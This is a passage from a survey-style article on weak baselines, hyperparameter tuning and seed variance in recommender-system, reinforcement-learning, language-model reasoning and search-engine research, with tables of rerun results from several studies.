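The most influential of the twelve papers was *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017), which argued that the dot product is too simple and limits matrix factorization. Its main model, NeuMF, passes the numbers representing the user and the item through a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) and combines the result with a weighted dot product. The original experiments used film ratings from MovieLens and saved images from Pinterest. For each user, the authors hid the most recent item and ranked it against 100 random items the user had not chosen. NeuMF beat every baseline on both datasets.

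Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues first reproduced these results, then found that the original code chose the number of passes through the training data by the hit rate on the test set. In their own comparison, they chose this number on validation data for every method, including NeuMF, but kept NeuMF's other published settings. The original authors had varied only the number of neighbours in their nearest-neighbour baseline, while Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also tuned its similarity formula, shrink term and data weighting.

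| Method | MovieLens, hit rate | MovieLens, NDCG | Pinterest, hit rate | Pinterest, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 45.3% | 0.254 | 27.4% | 0.141 |
| Item-based neighbours | 66.3% | 0.396 | 87.7% | 0.563 |
| RP3β (graph-based) | 67.6% | 0.401 | 88.0% | 0.569 |
| iALS (matrix factorization) | 71.1% | 0.438 | 87.6% | 0.559 |
| SLIM (linear) | 71.6% | 0.447 | 86.8% | 0.560 |
| EASE (linear) | 71.9% | 0.449 | 86.8% | 0.560 |
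| NeuMF | 70.9% | 0.435 | 87.8% | 0.558 |

The outcome depends on the baseline and the dataset. On MovieLens, NeuMF beat nearest neighbours by more than four points. It fell behind the linear models, but it trailed matrix factorization by less than 0.2 points, or about ten of the dataset's roughly 6,000 users. On Pinterest, NeuMF was slightly ahead of item-based neighbours on hit rate and slightly behind on NDCG. Only RP3β, which follows random walks between users and items, beat it on every Pinterest measure. Both RP3β and EASE, a linear model, appeared after NeuMF.

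Given these numbers, there is no longer evidence that NeuMF is generally more accurate than older methods, but most of the gaps are too small to show that it is less accurate. The difference in training time is clearer. On MovieLens, NeuMF took four hours to train on a graphics processor, while SLIM took four minutes on ordinary processors.

### Did the neural models need retuning?

The team kept the published settings because the data and evaluation procedures were those of the original papers. That reasoning is sensible, since the original authors had every incentive to find good settings for those datasets. But the rerun used validation data instead of the test score to decide when to stop training, and that may change which learning rate is best. Readers also cannot tell how many trials the original authors ran.

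The number of baselines creates a second imbalance. If a neural model is compared with eight baselines that are just as good, and the errors in their scores are independent, one of the baselines will score highest eight times out of nine. The true effect was probably smaller, because the methods shared a test set. It could still change the result of a close comparison such as NeuMF's on Pinterest, but it cannot explain a result like CDL's, where the baseline found more than three times as many articles.

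Two cases in the study provide a partial check. After the 2019 version appeared, NeuMF's developers sent new settings from different search ranges and small changes to the training procedure. These improved NeuMF slightly but did not change the conclusions. SpectralCF was the only neural model that the team retuned. It had done well only on the one dataset for which its developers supplied the training-test split, and the popular items differed greatly between the two parts of that split. With new random splits and new tuning, SpectralCF did worse than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

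Better evidence comes from studies that tuned all the methods in one framework. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) compared a dozen algorithms on three datasets. The newest neural models were not among the leaders, and simple linear models such as EASE did best on average. The largest dataset had just over half a million interactions, so this result may not hold for larger ones. Still, the result suggests that the 2021 study's main finding was not due only to leaving the neural models at their published settings.

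### MovieLens 10M and the Netflix Prize

In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) applied the same design to a different task, predicting how many stars a user will give a film. They measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better. Researchers had reported steady progress over five years on MovieLens 10M, a dataset of 10 million ratings. Rendle and colleagues reran two old versions of matrix factorization and compared their scores with the published scores of the new methods.

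| Method | Published RMSE | Rerun RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, gradient descent | 0.803 and 0.8256 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| MRMA, the best new method | 0.7634 | not rerun |

The Bayesian version averages the predictions of many plausible factorizations. Its score went from one of the worst published to a tie with MRMA, the best new method, as the gap between them shrank from 0.056 to a negligible 0.0001. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might also improve the newer methods.

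The published table already gave reason to doubt its results. Two of its entries, with errors of 0.8256 and 0.803, were essentially the same method under different names, and a third, at 0.7830, was the same model trained with a different algorithm. One published result for Bayesian matrix factorization had a standard deviation of only 0.0004, so here too repeated runs did not reveal the bad setup.

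The correction did not require a large search. For the gradient-descent version, Rendle and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and regularization, in ranges that had worked for the Netflix Prize, and then lengthened the lists of numbers to 512 entries. For the Bayesian version, they mainly used longer lists and more sampling steps. Their advantage was experience with matrix factorization, which an equal budget of trials would not have given a team that had never used the method.

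The Netflix Prize, a contest that ran until 2009, shows how long a research community can take to learn to use a simple method. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514, and the company offered a prize to the first team to reduce it by 10%. Early entrants using basic matrix factorization had errors of about 0.93 on the validation data. On the public test data, where errors were typically about 0.007 lower, published errors for the same method later fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. That improvement of 0.011 came from using the same model better, and it is slightly larger than the leading team's progress between the 2007 and 2008 prizes, from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

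Contestants had a reason to improve old methods, because a lower error counted however they achieved it. Rendle and colleagues argue that academic researchers lack this incentive, since journals and conferences rarely value a better score from a known method. They recommend standard benchmarks on which many groups tune the baselines over time, and advise against the usual practice of having researchers run many baselines from scratch for each paper.

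### The dispute over the dot product

*Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) tested NeuMF's central idea, that a learned function matches users with items better than a dot product. Rendle and colleagues tuned matrix factorization, which uses a dot product, on data held out from the training set and compared it with NeuMF's published results. Matrix factorization outperformed NeuMF at every list length and on every measure except one, where a version of NeuMF built from separately trained parts did better. At the largest size, matrix factorization had a hit rate of 72.9% on MovieLens and 89.0% on Pinterest.

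Those rates are 1.8 and 1.3 points higher than Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues obtained after 50 trials with iALS, another form of matrix factorization. The two forms use different training objectives, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. But the gap shows that a baseline can still have room to improve after a systematic search. On MovieLens, the margin by which NeuMF trailed matrix factorization grew from negligible to two points.

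Rendle and colleagues also explain why a close relative of matrix factorization did badly in the 2017 paper. That model gives each term of the dot product its own weight w:

score = w₁p₁q₁ + w₂p₂q₂ + … + w_d p_d q_d

Here p and q are the user's and item's numbers. To prevent overfitting, researchers usually add a penalty on the squares of p and q. But if the weights w have no penalty, training can halve every p and q and multiply every w by four. This leaves the scores unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the penalty no longer restrains the model. The weights add nothing useful, because p and q could absorb them.

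In theory, the perceptron should do at least as well as a dot product, since a large enough perceptron can approximate any continuous function. To test how much data it needs to learn a dot product, Rendle and colleagues generated artificial ratings from a dot product plus random noise. With 128 numbers per user and 128,000 users, the perceptron's error was still more than 0.02 above that of a true dot product. For comparison, reducing the error by 0.01 on the Netflix Prize took about a year. The dot product is also more practical because existing search algorithms can find its best matches among millions of items within milliseconds.

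Like the larger study, this comparison retuned only the baseline, and Rendle and colleagues concede that NeuMF might improve with a better setup. Anelli and Di Noia (2021), in *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization*, retrained both models. Matrix factorization again had the higher hit rate, by 73.1% to 69.5% on MovieLens and by 89.0% to 87.0% on Pinterest. However, they did not run a full new search for NeuMF, since they mostly reused earlier settings and varied only its size. They also found that the neural approach recommended a wider range of the catalogue and produced more varied lists, which are advantages that accuracy does not measure.

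Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) gave a theoretical reply in *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*. They showed that very large versions of the two models can represent similar functions, and that how well each generalises depends on whether it is tested on users and items seen in training or on new ones. The MovieLens and Pinterest results may therefore not hold for services where new users and items arrive constantly.

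### How to make any model win

*Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023) is the most extreme demonstration of unequal tuning. They ran seven neural models on three datasets, first with settings picked arbitrarily from plausible ranges and then after a search of 10 to 50 trials. The table gives NDCG at 10 and includes EASE, which they discuss separately from the seven neural models.

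| Dataset | Best untuned neural model | Worst tuned neural model | Most popular items | Best tuned neural model | Tuned EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.162 | 0.300 | 0.343 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.056 | 0.086 |
| Epinions | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.149 | 0.164 |

On every dataset, the worst tuned model beat all seven untuned ones. A researcher proposing any of these models could therefore have tuned only their own and reported a win over six recent competitors.

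This shows what is possible, but not how often it happens. The untuned models did far worse than recommending the most popular items to everyone, so readers would probably notice baselines this weak if a paper included that comparison. Baselines in published work usually have settings that worked on another dataset, so their handicap is likely to be smaller. Papers often omit the details needed to judge how large it is. Of 21 papers from 2022 that Shehzad and Jannach examined, only two fully documented the search and the chosen settings for all methods and datasets.

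The last column is relevant to whether the earlier reruns were fair, because the neural models got a new hyperparameter search there and EASE still came first on all three datasets. EASE has only one important hyperparameter, and with a random value for it, EASE would still have ranked about midway among the tuned neural models. However, the searches for the neural models were short, and Shehzad and Jannach warn against drawing conclusions from the order of the tuned models.

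### Diffusion models and other recent recommenders

Researchers have since adapted diffusion models from image generation to recommendation. DiffRec, from 2023, treats a user's recorded history as a noisy version of their preferences and is trained to remove the noise. In a 2025 preprint, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach tested four diffusion recommenders presented in 2023 and 2024 at SIGIR, a leading information retrieval conference. For each, at least one existing baseline did as well or better. The accuracy of some of the models varied by as much as 18% between runs, so a gain of a few percent in a single run would be weak evidence of an improvement.

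The published version, *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema, 2026), covers nine algorithms. Only 25% of the reported results were fully reproducible. The earlier study's figure of 12 out of 26 counted papers with usable code and data, so the two figures are not comparable. Well-tuned simpler methods also beat the scores that the original papers reported for the diffusion models, so mistakes in rerunning those models cannot explain the simpler methods' success.

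Benigni and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between diffusion models and the standard test is a more fundamental problem than tuning. A diffusion model can generate many plausible histories for the same user, but the test rewards a single, nearly fixed list. The published models suppress most of this variety, which removes much of the reason to use diffusion. A newer framework, *Eval4DiRec* (2026), provides shared code and data for evaluating diffusion recommenders under common conditions.

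Research on intent-aware recommenders, which try to infer what a user is currently looking for, has the same weaknesses. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) found in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* that none of the papers they examined shared the code for its baselines. They fear that real progress may be quite limited.

Many of these studies share authors, and Jannach worked on most of them, so they are not fully independent. But other groups have reached similar conclusions about particular methods. According to Benigni and colleagues, Rendle and others found in 2022 that iALS, a method from 2008, was still competitive when properly tuned. In 2024, Milogradskii and others found that a well-implemented version of BPR, a ranking method from 2009, could match several of the leading models at the time.

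### More data and richer data

Most of these reruns used only records of which users chose which items, and these datasets were often small. The Netflix Prize dataset had 100 million ratings, but Benigni and colleagues note that researchers later returned to much smaller datasets because many neural models scale poorly. A simple model may capture most of the information in such a dataset, leaving a neural network little more to learn.

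Mult-VAE was the only neural model in the 2021 study that clearly beat the older baselines, and it did so on a large dataset, MovieLens 20M. It compresses a user's history into a short code and uses the code to predict other items. Its NDCG at 100 was 0.416, compared with 0.402 for SLIM, and it trained in 21 minutes, while SLIM took almost two hours. On the Netflix data, SLIM had a slightly higher NDCG, while Mult-VAE found a slightly larger share of the hidden items. EASE, published a year after Mult-VAE, scored slightly higher than it on most measures. A 2023 comparison that Benigni and colleagues describe found that some graph neural networks also beat traditional methods on certain datasets.

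Rendle and colleagues stress that their results for the dot product are not an argument against neural networks in recommendation. A network can turn a user's characteristics into a list of numbers that represents the user, and a dot product can then match that list with the items. Many successful image classifiers and language models also use a deep network followed by a dot product.

Extra information can also help simple methods a great deal. On MovieLens 10M, adding the date of each rating to Bayesian matrix factorization reduced the error from 0.7633 to 0.7587. Adding information about which films each user had rated, and which users had rated each film, reduced it further to 0.7485. The total gain of 0.015 is close to the 0.018 improvement in the best published score between 2013 and 2017. Part of the gain came from using data on which films users had rated in the test set, though not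 the ratings themselves, and the results were slightly worse without it.

In one of the article-recommendation experiments, a neural model did make better use of extra information than the simple methods. With ten saved articles per user, simple content-based methods easily beat CDL. But with only one, CDL was far better than all the baselines, including those that used the articles' content, on one of the two article collections. Its successor also beat the baselines on that dataset. Neural models may therefore be most useful when a service has little data about each user but a lot about the items.

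Shehzad and Jannach report that major online platforms now often use deep learning for recommendations. This suggests the companies find it useful, but adoption does not show how much of the benefit comes from the network and how much from the data they feed it. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that users do not always prefer the recommendations of the method with the highest accuracy on past data. A company choosing between two systems would therefore also need to test them on its own users.

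## Deep reinforcement learning: repeated runs and large sweeps

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards from one attempt at the task, often with later rewards counting for less:

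return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a hyperparameter, usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

An agent's actions determine what data it learns from, so a few unlucky actions early in training can lead to a very different policy. Two runs of a recommender model, by contrast, train on the same records. Reinforcement learning researchers have therefore paid particular attention to chance variation between runs, and much of their evidence comes from repeated runs and large sweeps of settings.

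### Four algorithms at their default settings

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR, four algorithms often used as baselines. The agents controlled simulated robots, mainly the one-legged Hopper and a running robot called HalfCheetah. They started from default settings, changed one thing at a time and ran each version with five seeds. The table shows some of the resulting average returns.

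| What changed | Robot | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's policy network, from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 | HalfCheetah | 2,201 to −1,180 |
| The same change | Hopper | 2,790 to 61 |
| TRPO's code (three public versions) | HalfCheetah | 1,939, 834 and 205 |
| DDPG's code (three public versions) | HalfCheetah | 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 |

Both network sizes were common in published work. The standard errors for PPO on HalfCheetah were 323 and 444, so a drop of almost 3,400 points is too large to attribute to chance.

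Reward scale also mattered. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the size of the errors the network learns from, but not which policy is best. In one experiment on HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when this number was below 0.01. The effect varied between robots and depended on whether the network used layer normalisation.

These experiments measured sensitivity and did not give the algorithms equal tuning, so they cannot show which algorithm is best. Henderson and colleagues point out that PPO may need a different learning rate or clipping limit with the larger network. With that network, the policy changed about 34 times as much per update as with the small one, by a standard measure of the difference between policies. The return of −1,180 therefore came from running a large network with settings that suited a small one.

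The results for different code show more directly that baselines can be unreliable. A researcher comparing a new method with TRPO on HalfCheetah could get a baseline score of 1,939 or 205, depending on which version of the TRPO code they downloaded.

The choice of robot also changed the ranking. On HalfCheetah, DDPG had the highest return (5,037) and TRPO the lowest (1,255), but on Swimmer, TRPO had the highest (214) and DDPG the lowest (31). Swimmer returns can also mislead, because an agent can get about 130 by curling up and flailing without really swimming.

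### When identical runs look different

Henderson and colleagues also trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups' learning curves was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). A valid test would produce a p-value this low only about once in 600 comparisons of identical algorithms. The experiment therefore shows that a false difference can look convincing, but not how often this happens.

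Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs that differ only by chance. They took 42 runs of DDPG with the same settings and repeatedly compared two randomly drawn groups. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test found a false difference about 10% of the time, twice its nominal rate of 5%. The false positive rate of Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, was only slightly above 5%.

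They also showed how to choose the number of seeds before running an experiment. With N seeds per method and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, Welch's test uses

t = difference in means / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

Colas and colleagues ran a pilot comparing two versions of DDPG with five seeds each. The mean returns were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the difference was not significant (t = 1.85). If the true difference is the observed 1,382 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level would fail to detect it 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% with ten. A two-sided test, which doesn't assume in advance which version is better, would fail to detect it about 30% of the time with ten. When they ran ten seeds, they found a significant difference.

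This calculation depends on accurate estimates of the standard deviations, and five runs often give estimates that are too low. In another of their examples, a large but plausible underestimate cut the recommended number of seeds from 17 to 7. They advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot, which is more than most published papers of the time used for their final results.

A trained agent's score also varies from game to game. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained Atari agents with ten seeds per algorithm and game, then had each agent play 100 games. One algorithm averaged 2,425 points on Q\*bert, but its scores fell into two clusters and few games ended near the average. A researcher who records only a few games per agent could mistake this variation for a difference between seeds. Playing more games reduces this risk and takes little compute, since it requires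 no further training.

### Where PPO's advantage came from

PPO usually beat TRPO, and running more seeds would not have explained why. PPO appeared in 2017 as a refinement of TRPO, and researchers also use both to train agents under safety constraints. Both algorithms estimate from recent experience which actions did better than expected, then make those actions more likely. The estimates are reliable only for policies close to the one that gathered the data, so both algorithms try to limit how much each update changes the policy.

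TRPO limits a measure of the difference between the old and new action probabilities. PPO works with the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is how much better the action was than expected, and the clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1. If ε is 0.2 and the probability of a good action has already risen by 20%, raising it further does not improve the objective.

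Researchers widely attributed PPO's higher returns to its clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other additions in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, sometimes lowers the learning rate during training, and starts from specially scaled weights. The TRPO baselines lacked these additions.

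Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the nine additions in all 16 combinations on two simulated robots, with five seeds and a separate learning rate search for each combination. PPO reached its highest returns in the search only with all three of the additions just mentioned. They then compared PPO without the additions and TRPO with them, training at least 80 agents for each estimate. The additions affected returns much more than the choice between PPO's update and TRPO's, and they accounted for most of PPO's gain over TRPO.

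Clipping did not keep the probability ratios between the new and old policies within its limit. The two policies are identical at the start of each update, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. That step can be large enough to push ratios past the limit, and in the experiments the largest ratios consistently exceeded it.

An equal tuning budget would not have corrected the original comparison, because tuning TRPO's usual hyperparameters cannot add reward scaling if the code doesn't implement it. The remedy was to give both algorithms the same components, which requires reading the code as well as the paper. PPO's other advantage over TRPO is a simpler update that takes less computation.

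### Summarising results from a few runs

Running many seeds is practical for simple simulated robots but takes a lot of computation for large collections of games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. They therefore studied Atari 100k, a smaller benchmark that allows an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, and papers usually report the median across games. Most published results came from three or five runs.

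Agarwal and colleagues ran five influential algorithms 100 times each, then drew smaller samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. They found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, comparing one algorithm, SPR, with itself could produce a difference of 20%. The median was also biased. SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between samples of 5 runs and samples of 100, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over DrQ.

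They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. For scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 9, the ordinary mean is 1.5, almost entirely because of the one game with a score of 9. The median is 0.4 and would stay the same if the 0.9 fell to 0.6. The interquartile mean is 0.45, the average of the middle four scores. In their experiments, its confidence intervals were much narrower than the median's.

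Agarwal and colleagues also disagree with Colas and colleagues about significance tests. They prefer confidence intervals, because readers often take a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Neither approach works well with very few runs. With three runs, the bootstrap intervals Agarwal and colleagues recommend are too narrow.

Agarwal and colleagues found that one published ranking was wrong for a reason unrelated to the number of runs. CURL had appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, but CURL's published evaluation reported maximum scores, while the usual practice is to average performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result, and their runs strongly supported DER as the better algorithm.

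### The JumpStart sweep

None of these statistical tools can show how an algorithm would have done with better hyperparameters. Omi and colleagues addressed this in their September 2026 JumpStart study of offline policy learning. Offline learning trains an agent on recorded attempts at a task, without letting it try out actions, so it is useful when practice is slow, expensive or dangerous.

The team trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of GPU time. Half of the datasets involve controlling simulated robots or moving through mazes. The other half are Atari games, which only five of the algorithms ran on. Most algorithms got about 200 trials on each dataset they ran on.

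To see what tuning changed, Omi and colleagues also ran five of the algorithms from their developers' original code, with published settings or the developers' tuning advice. Two of these, BCQ and IQL, estimate how good each action is while avoiding actions that the recorded data don't support. With the original code, BCQ outperformed IQL on the 49 control datasets in this comparison. After tuning, IQL had a higher interquartile mean than BCQ and a smaller average shortfall from the performance in the recorded data. Tuning may not explain the whole reversal, because the tuned versions also used different code.

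Simple methods gained from tuning too. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, often came near the bottom of earlier rankings but finished around the middle on the control tasks. On Atari, a version that copies only the more successful attempts scored highest, with an interquartile mean of 0.99. Plain behaviour cloning scored 0.95, the more elaborate CQL 0.91, and BCQ only 0.05. The top three scores have overlapping uncertainty ranges, so their order is not secure.

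CQL came last on the control tasks. To check for a mistake in their version, the team ran the original CQL code on most of the same datasets, and it did about as well as theirs.

Omi and colleagues measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so if 9 pairs switch places, τ is 0.6. On the control tasks, most of the improvement in scores came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking kept moving towards its final order after that. On Atari, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. The Atari ranking probably stabilized early partly because it included only five algorithms, one of them far behind the others.

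Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. But they judged smaller searches by how well they agreed with the full sweep of 200 trials. Agreement necessarily becomes perfect as a search approaches 200 trials, so the comparison cannot show that 200 were enough.

The tuned scores also depend on a researcher being able to test each finished policy in the simulator and keep the best. Someone who uses offline learning because mistakes are dangerous may not be able to do this, and could get a different ranking.

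### How the choice of datasets changed the winner

ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, performed best overall across the 57 control datasets, but the best algorithm varied with the source of the recorded attempts.

| Source of the recorded attempts | Datasets | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | IQL |
| Hand-written controllers | 8 | BCQ |
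| People | 7 | ACT |
| Trained agents combined with a planner | 6 | ACT |
| Policies that imitate other data | 4 | Decision Transformer |

The average agreement between the rankings for two sources was about 0.17. Rankings for random groups of datasets of the same sizes agreed more, at about 0.26, so the groups' small size does not fully explain the low agreement. A ranking based on one kind of data does not reliably predict the ranking on another kind.

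Omi and colleagues also drew thousands of random subsets of the control datasets. An algorithm other than ACT came first on both measures in about 25% of subsets with 10 datasets, 21% with 15 and 15% with 20. They searched the subsets and found one of 12 datasets in which BCQ clearly came first, and one of 10 in which Decision Transformer did. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer used 12 control datasets, so a benchmark of normal size is small enough that the choice of datasets can easily favour one algorithm, deliberately or not.

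Most of the algorithms also score about the same on many of the datasets. On the 28 datasets that use standard simulated robots, such as Hopper and HalfCheetah, seven of the ten algorithms had an interquartile mean between 1.017 and 1.035, where 1 is the average performance in the recorded data. The overall ranking therefore probably depends mostly on the other 29 datasets.

The sweep also produced better starting settings for researchers who can't run a sweep themselves. For six algorithms, the team took the median of each hyperparameter among the best 10% of trials, then tested the resulting settings on 25 datasets not used to choose them. The interquartile mean rose from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70, compared with 0.93 after full tuning. A baseline with these settings would be much harder to beat than one with the usual defaults, and the researcher would not need to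 do any extra tuning.

### Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also improve language models at mathematics, by rewarding written solutions that reach the right answer. In early 2025, several groups reported large gains from this method on small, openly available models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated the released models under standard conditions, with a suitable prompt format and separately tuned sampling settings for each. They did not retrain any models, so a seed here fixes only the random choices a model makes while writing its answers.

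The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of competition problems, averaged over ten seeds. The last four models started from R1-Distill and were trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (1.5 billion weights) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 |
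| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 |

The Open-RS models were originally reported to gain 10 to 15 points. In the new evaluation, the three models gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points on AIME 2024, and none of these gains was significant. DeepScaleR's improvement held up, at about 8 points on both AIME sets. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on the 2024 problems but 4.7 on the newer ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues take declines like this as a sign that models overfitted to the older benchmark.

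They found no significant improvement for STILL-3. That conclusion seems too strict for AIME 2024, where its 6-point gain is about 2.6 times the standard error implied by the ten evaluations. However, it gained less than 2 points on the other two sets in the table, so there is little evidence of a general improvement.

Gains were more consistent when reinforcement learning started from a base model without this earlier training. Oat-Zero raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 64.3% to 79.4%, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and 0.1 on AIME 2025. One model, Open Reasoner Zero, beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of six benchmarks. The paper describes the model as ahead on all six, but the paper's table shows it 3.3 points behind on Minerva.

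Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, gave larger gains than reinforcement learning, and those gains carried over better to new problems. The fine-tuning that produced OpenThinker raised an instruction-tuned Qwen model's score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. But OpenThinker learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, so the comparison does not show that imitation works better than reinforcement learning given the same resources.

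### How much came from seeds and prompts

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing either the random seed or the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster moved them by up to 8 points. Switching from one evaluation program to another lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another's unchanged.

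Instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics prompt in the chat format from their training, and consistently did worse without that format. Limits on answer length also lowered scores by cutting off solutions before the end.

The study doesn't estimate how much each of these causes contributed to the published gains. Seed noise is an unlikely explanation in at least one case. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that the Open-RS developers sampled 32 answers per problem in their own evaluation, and averaging that many should reduce seed noise to about one point. A reported gain of 10 points or more probably came from differences in how the developers tested the model and its baseline.

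### Spending a limited number of runs

Repeated runs measure the effect of chance and also show how often a method fails, which a single tuned score cannot. The failure rate matters to anyone who can train only once, since a method with a high average score may still fail one time in five. Tuning, on the other hand, can show that a method scored poorly because of its settings, as PPO with the larger network may have.

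With 60 runs per method, a team could try 50 settings and repeat the best one ten times, or try six settings with ten seeds each. The JumpStart results favour the first plan for control tasks, because six trials would usually miss much of the available improvement. To avoid the selection effect, the ten repeats should use new seeds and exclude the winning trial.

Omi and colleagues also tested a way to get both kinds of information from one sweep. They averaged the best quarter of each algorithm's trials, so the result depends less on a single lucky run. For the control tasks, the resulting ranking by interquartile mean agreed closely with one from separate runs using five new seeds (τ = 0.94). This average favours algorithms that work well over much of the search space, so an algorithm that does very well only in a narrow range of settings will rank lower than its best score would suggest.

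## Surveys of published papers: how common weak baselines are

Researchers usually rerun a comparison because they already doubt it, so reruns can show that weak baselines occur in many fields, but not what share of papers have them. To estimate that share, researchers have to define a set of papers and judge each by the same rule. A few groups have done this, mostly by reading papers rather than retraining models.

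### Search engines

Information retrieval, the study of search engines, suits this kind of survey because its researchers share test collections. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation, supplies documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant. Teams submit rankings of the documents, and TREC publishes their scores. The usual score, average precision, is higher when relevant documents rank near the top, much like MAP@R in image retrieval.

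Anyone can therefore check a later paper's baseline against the scores teams achieved when the collection was new. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) did this for papers from two conferences, SIGIR (1998–2008) and CIKM (2004–2008). According to their workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, 108 papers reported scores for standard search tasks on TREC collections, and those scores showed no upward trend over the decade. Only three papers had a result above the best automatic TREC entry for the same collection. On one collection, the free search program Terrier beat all but four of the results published after its release in 2005. Scores did rise on another task, finding key web pages on a topic, so the survey could detect progress.

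Lin (2018) quotes the survey's conclusion that there was "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved" in a decade or more. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) showed that this conclusion was too strong. TREC queries come with a short title and longer descriptions, and the best TREC scores usually came from systems that used the full text. The survey's graphs compared results for every query length with the best TREC score. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared title-only results with the best title-only entry, several papers had beaten it, and on two collections most had, although many baselines were still weak.

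In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) searched 11 journals and conferences from 2005 to 2018, along with Google Scholar, for papers that used a 2004 TREC collection, and found 109 with usable scores. They compared each paper's baseline with the median TREC entry from 2004, which scored 0.258. The baseline scored lower in 36 papers (33%), including 8 of the 18 that used neural methods.

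The share of papers with a weak baseline depends heavily on the standard used. In 65 of the 109 papers (60%), even the best result scored below an untuned version of RM3, an established method that adds related words to a query. By that standard, well over half of the papers probably had a weak baseline. However, some of the papers were about speed or theory and didn't aim for a higher score.

### Network pruning

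Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster. For *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues tried to collect every paper that proposed a pruning method. They began with widely cited papers and the work citing them, went through a year of proceedings from five conferences, and added any pruning paper that a paper already in the set compared against. This gave 81 papers, all but two published since 2010.

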